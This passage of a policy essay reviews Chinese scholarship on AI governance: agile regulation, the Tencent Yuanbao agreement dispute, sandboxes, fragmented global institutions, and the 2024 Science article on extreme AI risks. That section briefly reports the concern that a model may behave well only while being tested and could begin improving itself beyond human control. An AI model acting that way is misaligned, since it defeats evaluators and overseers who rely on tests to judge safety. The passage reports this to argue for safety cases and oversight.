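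Her best example concerns Yuanbao, Tencent's AI assistant. In early 2025 its user agreement gave Tencent a permanent, irrevocable and free right to use whatever people uploaded or generated. Users protested, and some refused to use the product. Between 1 and 5 March Tencent revised the agreement three times, confirmed that users or other rights holders kept their rights, turned off, by default, the use of their content to improve the model, and apologised. The government made no statement, and Jiang suggests that it may not have had time to learn of the dispute.

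No regulator is likely to act that quickly. But users could read the agreement and easily move to another chatbot, whereas someone refused a loan by a bank's algorithm may never learn why and may have nowhere else to go. China also had a personal information law by then, so Tencent may have been thinking about the regulator as well as its customers.

Jiang accepts that voluntary governance has limits. She wants the state to punish malicious uses severely, set stricter controls for military and financial AI, and compel companies to be open about their algorithms, because often only the developers know how these work. She quotes Xue to support the view that governance is not the opposite of innovation. The two approaches can work together, with voluntary rules dealing with visible problems where users have a choice, and a quick regulator stepping in where those rules fail. The disagreement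 is about how often they will fail.

### Trust, uncertainty and official discretion

Agile governance depends on trust. Zhu (2026), in *A point–line–plane analysis of China's agile approach to AI governance*, finds that trust is easier to build in some areas than in others. Zhu identifies six main groups with a stake in Chinese AI policy. Their interests align on strengthening China's AI, compete over what responsible AI should mean, and conflict over generative AI. In Zhu's view, whether the approach stays immature or becomes a model worth following will depend on trust. If Zhu is right, the partnership that Xue describes is weakest in generative AI, where the technology is changing fastest.

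The best reply comes from Chen and Xu's *State, Society, and Market*, which disputes the common assumption that the Chinese state simply imposes its rules on AI. Chen and Xu examine official, industry and company documents on protecting minors from online addiction and regulating content, and find that the state, companies and society produced the rules together. This shows that cooperation can happen even when one party is much more powerful, but not that companies could safely refuse. They also say that politically sensitive areas need separate study, and trust would be tested most in those areas.

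Flexible rules may also lead companies to delay investing, because they don't know what next year's rules will be, and officials who can easily change a rule can use it to favour or punish. One example is the crackdown on China's technology companies, which began in 2020 and continued in 2021. It cost them more than 1 trillion US dollars in market value, according to Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More*, an interview with a legal scholar who has written a book on Chinese technology regulation. Zhang sees few if any benefits, and thinks the campaign entrenched the leading companies, failed to encourage new ones and badly damaged investors' confidence.

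Kuo raised the crackdown in his interview with Xue and asked whether it was a failure of the model or "agility of a different kind". It was a failure by the standard of "fast process and light force", because regulators moved fast but used heavy force and gave companies little chance to adjust first. A defender could reply that officials had left the platforms alone for too long and that earlier, smaller steps would have made the campaign unnecessary. That is a reasonable argument for agile governance, but it implies that China was not practising it.

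Regulation that is too lenient can also fail. *Ecosystem Transition and System Innovation of Inclusive Regulation for Emerging Industries* follows the market for long-term rental flats in Nanjing, where inclusive regulation helped companies such as Danke to grow. Regulators had not updated their methods and did not coordinate well when a major outside shock hit, and the business collapsed. The case does not involve AI, but there too, lenient early regulation is safe only if someone is ready to update it.

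Several scholars have suggested ways to make flexible regulation more predictable. Wang (2025), a legal researcher at the University of Hong Kong, recommends passing laws in phases, alongside local experiments and national standards, so that companies can anticipate future rules. Xu, in *Experimentalist Governance*, also proposes protecting people's rights and allowing exemptions from liability. An exemption could cover, for example, a company that took part honestly in an official trial that went wrong.

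The government has moved in this direction. According to Huang and Qin's *技术平权视角下适应新业态发展的新型监管方式研究* (2026), the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 is the first to mention regulatory sandboxes and trigger-based regulation for emerging industries. In a sandbox, companies test new products under supervision and with some rules relaxed. Under trigger-based regulation, officials step in when a specified condition occurs. Huang and Qin recommend sandboxes for the unknown risks of a new technology and triggers for the risks of a mature one.

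A published trigger would address much of the complaint about discretion, because companies would know in advance what would make the regulator act. It would also remove some of the flexibility that makes the method attractive, because a government that promises not to act until a threshold is crossed cannot easily respond to a danger the threshold doesn't cover. No design removes this trade-off, though independent review of officials' decisions would make wide discretion less dangerous.

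Kuo also asked Xue whether other countries could adopt the model, which depends partly on review of that kind. The tools already exist elsewhere. Lü, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Agile*, compare AI sandboxes in nine countries and find that governments are still experimenting with how to design them and differ over the sandboxes' legal basis and limits. Ling and Ma, in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* (2025), see "partner-type" regulation in both China and Britain. A country with strong courts could probably borrow the quick, provisional rules, but companies could sue over each revision, and regulators would have to defend it in court.

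## What do the authors think global AI governance lacks?

A government can revise its own rules on AI, but it depends on other governments to deal with systems that people build or misuse elsewhere. In 2021 Jia and Xue compared how China and other countries handle the ethical problems and safety risks of AI. In 2024 Jia, Yu Hanzhi and Xue wrote about the "deficits" (赤字) of a new stage in global AI governance. Chinese diplomats often use this word for a gap between the governance the world needs and the governance it has. Xue returned to the subject in the 2025 symposium in *Exploration and Free Views*.

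In the abstract of their 2024 paper on international governance, Xue and Zhao write that governing AI is difficult because countries have unequal capabilities, old ways of governing clash with new ones, and domestic and global issues increasingly spill over into each other. A national rule on training data, for example, also affects foreign developers who want to sell in that market. They describe a system in which companies, experts and other stakeholders take part alongside governments, but sovereign states compete for strategic advantage.

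Their remedies are shared principles, agile classification, "connection bodies" and "technical autonomy". Connection bodies would presumably link existing organisations rather than replace them. "Technical autonomy" is less clear. It could mean that engineers govern themselves through technical standards, which would probably help countries cooperate, or that each country controls its own technology, which might divide them.

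### Many bodies and no one in charge

Xue describes the institutional problem as a regime complex. Others had applied the idea to AI before him: the 2024 report by I-AIIG and Alibaba lists a 2018 article by Lu Chuanying and John Mallery that looks at global AI governance through regime complex theory. That report, Xue's own remarks and Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a study from Fudan University, between them name these bodies and many more:

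| Body or process | Role in AI governance |
|---|---|
| OECD, World Health Organization, International Telecommunication Union | Principles and norms for AI |
| UNESCO | Guidance on generative AI in education and research |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts who assess the evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Talks on policy, first held in Geneva in July 2026 |
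| AI summits (Britain 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, Delhi 2026) | Began with safety, later turned to development and investment |
| BRICS, a group of large emerging economies | Leaders' declaration that puts the UN at the centre |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China's project for cooperation, especially with poorer countries |

In a conversation with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, Xue said that such mechanisms overlap and even conflict. Countries then face a "maze of rules" that cost a lot to carry out and achieve much less than they should, according to Tracking People's Daily's translation, *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*. A company selling a diagnostic tool in ten countries, for instance, might have to follow health guidance from one international body, a European law and several national standards, and document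 the same tests differently for each.

Xue clearly regards this as a fault, but he does not propose a single world authority. He wants the UN to be the "main channel" and China to encourage and join other bilateral and multilateral talks as well. That makes sense if the bodies do different jobs. A dispute that blocks one forum need not stop work in another, and health officials know more about medical AI than diplomats do. Problems arise when several bodies write rules on the same subject, and Xue does not tell *People's Daily* whose rules should then take precedence.

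I-AIIG and Alibaba suggest more practical steps. Each country would open a "single window" for international contacts on AI governance, and countries would discuss recognising one another's test results. Mutual recognition would spare the company above many of its repeated tests without requiring all ten countries to pass the same law. Wang Jingyu, who wrote another paper with Xue in 2024, co-wrote the report and Liang Zheng reviewed it, but Xue is not one of its authors.

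The diagnosis is fairly common among Chinese scholars. Han Yonghui, Zhou Gangjun and Xu Cuifen (2024), in *人工智能全球治理的现状、困境和中国路径*, also complain of weak coordination. They add that developing countries are largely absent from the talks, that states increasingly use rules as weapons, and that results fall short of promises. These sources contain no estimate of how much harm the overlap does, so it is hard to say whether it is a serious obstacle or mainly an irritation.

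### Why cooperation is difficult

Xue sees rivalry between countries as the deeper cause. He told *People's Daily* that governments reached agreement on climate change when countries were relatively willing to cooperate, whereas AI took off just as geopolitical risks were rising. The leading countries therefore compete and have little trust in each other. He blames "a few countries" for restricting technology, talent and data, and for damaging once closely connected research and industrial networks.

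The other two scholars in the conversation suggest that cooperation would be difficult even without this rivalry. Tang Shiqi of Peking University says AI lacks a clear "governance anchor point", because officials can observe trade and climate change through physical things, while algorithms, data and models move freely online. Song Guoyou of Fudan University points out that AI affects countries unequally, and that some less developed ones are unenthusiastic about joint governance because they have not yet felt AI's impact. He adds that large AI companies have doubts about any government-led system.

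Tang's point is a little too strong, because computing power depends on chips and data centres, which officials can count. Song's point about companies usefully adds to Xue's account, which in this conversation focuses on states. If the companies that build the most advanced models resist common rules, better relations between Washington and Beijing would solve only part of the problem.

Xue was more hopeful when he spoke to American listeners on 30 April 2026, at a meeting Senator Sanders had convened in Washington. I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) records his answers. He said it was inaccurate to say that the United States and China are in an AI race. He sees the real competition as one among companies everywhere, and thinks a disruptive innovation could put new countries in the lead. He proposed that the two governments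 work together on safety standards, safety technologies and emergency protocols, and on helping poorer countries build their capacity.

This is hard to reconcile with his description of the leading countries as competitors rather than cooperators. Perhaps he means that they compete but share an interest in safety, which is a reasonable position. His emphasis still changes with the audience, so any one of these speeches may not represent his settled view.

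### What the *Science* article adds

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), the *Science* article that Xue signed with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others, mainly warns that coordination does not help much if no one has the power to stop a dangerous system. Bengio, Hinton and Yao have all won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Most of the 25 authors are based outside China, but Yao chairs I-AIIG's academic committee and Zhang Yaqin, another signatory, sits on it.

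They think too little effort goes into AI safety. Investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, while only an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. So they ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

They also want to put the burden of proof on developers. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails a task in one test may manage it in a slightly different setting or after more training. An advanced model might also behave well only because it is being tested. So the developer should make a "safety case", as companies do in aviation and medical devices, which is a structured argument with evidence and claims that others can check. It identifies the hazards, explains how the company will reduce them and shows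 that the system will not cross certain red lines.

Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, hire experts to examine the argument, run their own tests and hold the company liable if its claims were false. They would need well-funded institutions that can act quickly. They would also need information, so Bengio and colleagues call for incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, a register of advanced systems and monitoring of supercomputer use. Outside auditors would have access to a model's inner workings from the start of its development. Small, predictable models and low-risk academic research would be exempt from most of the paperwork.

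Bengio and colleagues, including Xue, want strict requirements to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, and to relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on such a rule, because it imposes little burden if the danger never arrives. This proposal is the most useful one for Xue's Chinese papers because it offers a possible trigger for the circuit breaker that he and Jiang proposed a year later.

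The safety case also fits awkwardly with agile governance, in which officials and companies learn about the risks together. Bengio and colleagues accept that governments may lack the expertise, but conclude that the company must bear the burden of proof. If nobody can show that a powerful system is safe, an agile regulator might issue a provisional rule and watch the results, whereas under the *Science* proposals the developer would have failed to make its case. Xue told Sanders that regulators should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, "except for clear danger to public interests", but the *Science* article is about dangers that may not be clear until it is too late.

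Xue's own institute, I-AIIG, took a very different position in its report with Alibaba that summer. The two organizations warned against regulating too far ahead of the technology and called a lack of development the greatest risk. Bengio and colleagues wrote that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. Alibaba sells AI models, which may explain part of the difference, but two of the report's four authors came from I-AIIG.

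Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management (清华大学公共管理学院) published the *Science* article in English with a slightly milder Chinese translation. The translators left out the demand for whistleblower protections and incident reporting. The authors wrote that regulators "can and should" require access for outside auditors, but the translators dropped "should". They also condensed several other passages, so these changes may be simple abridgement.

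The article has 25 authors, so Xue may have pressed for some of its proposals and merely accepted others. His later remarks are better evidence of his own priorities. In a July 2026 interview with *People's Daily*, translated by Pekingnology (2026), he described loss of control as the most worrying kind of AI risk and said that humanity must keep ultimate control. Asked whether a pause in AI development could work, he did not answer directly, but said that AI might begin to improve itself without human engineers and that this stage "must be avoided". He did not ask for safety cases or a fixed share of research budgets in that interview or in his published answers to Sanders.

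### The diagnosis in 2026

The UN's timetable supports Xue's point about the pacing problem. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, dates the idea for such a body to 2020. The UN set up the body in October 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT appeared. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in July 2026, when the Scientific Panel had only preliminary findings for governments to discuss. Three months earlier, Xue had told Sanders that international efforts were "not enough and not very effective".

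The evidence on fragmentation is mixed. Yao argues that separate processes are giving way to a system centred on the UN, with regional groups attached to it. Some evidence supports this. The UN now has an office that coordinates its digital work, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue, and the BRICS leaders explicitly rejected fragmentation and duplication. In 2024, I-AIIG and Alibaba had recommended a scientific body like the UN's climate panel, and Xue supported both the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue. A gap that he and his colleagues had identified is starting to close, although many others had called for similar bodies.

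Yao also finds that competition between great powers is making fragmentation worse. Both findings can be true, because diplomats may bring their discussions together at the UN while governments keep dividing the technology itself through export controls, rival alliances and incompatible standards. The new UN bodies can help with the complicated rules but have little control over the supply of chips.

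Xue's account fits less well with the shift from safety towards innovation and investment that Yao reports at the Paris and Delhi summits. Yao also reports that Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes. China's policies, too, increasingly promote the use of AI throughout the economy. Rivalry probably encouraged these changes, since no country wants to fall behind, but many governments also wanted growth for its own sake. Governments may lack the desire to use a forum for safety more than they lack a forum.

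### Does the new organisation fill a gap or create one?

China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In the July interview, Xue rejected the idea that it would replace the UN in some areas. He said the UN, with 193 member states, can give a decision legitimacy, but many issues also need someone to do practical work. He hoped more countries would join the new body to do this work.

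An obvious objection is that another organisation would further complicate the regime complex. China's own 2025 action plan for global AI governance strengthens this objection because it calls for coordination among standards bodies to prevent a race to invent new systems that replace old ones, as China Daily reports. A body that trained officials, shared computing power or helped to build language models would add little complexity. But Yao writes that China also wants the organisation to promote a fairer global governance framework, which brings it closer to the UN's work. Xue's division of labour would hold only if the members left rule-making to the UN.

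Critics can also object that the organisation would serve Chinese influence. Xue openly acknowledges the benefits for China. He expects Chinese companies to deploy AI systems and build infrastructure in partner countries, and to bring home applications they develop there. He also says that China should lead and that there is little reason to expect more from the United States at present. The state newspaper China Daily describes the broader Global Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in September 2025, as a move towards a more active role in shaping international arrangements.

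Malaysia shows how commerce and dependence can go together. Yao praises it as the first country in Southeast Asia to build a complete "sovereign" AI system, but part of that system runs on Chinese chips and open-source models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Malaysian engineers have more control with open-source models because they can adapt them and run them within the country, though Malaysia still has to import new chips.

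The reply is that poorer countries are already dependent and have little say. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, the Fudan centre that produced Yao's study, argues that the gap in AI capability weakens their voice in setting agendas and standards. Local needs can go unmet as a result. Xue's interviewer had met an Ethiopian representative who valued Chinese AI because it supported Amharic, which has more than 100 million users. Responses to China's proposals are also evidence of demand. According to I-AIIG and Alibaba, more than 140 countries co-sponsored China's resolution on AI capacity building, which the UN General Assembly adopted in July 2024. Xue's interviewer said that by July 2026, 29 countries, most of them in the Global South, had responded to China's latest initiative.

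These facts show that poorer countries want access to AI, but a government can receive models, training and data centres without having any influence over the standards that come with them. Xue told *People's Daily* that a few technologically powerful countries should not decide the rules for everyone, and that countries of all sizes should take part as equals. The new organisation would meet Xue's criteria if small members could set its agenda and outvote its founder, and if they could use its help without having to buy Chinese systems.

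Equal participation is also more important for some problems than for others. Xue thinks perhaps only China and the United States now have the resources to develop the largest models. If so, an agreement between those two could do much to prevent loss of control, even if no one else signed it. Sharing the benefits of AI and writing rules for its everyday use concern every country, so the UN's wide membership may justify its slowness there. Xue makes proposals for both the two countries and the wider forum, but he offers more on the latter. For China and the United States, he suggests common standards and emergency protocols without explaining how either side would check that the other complied.
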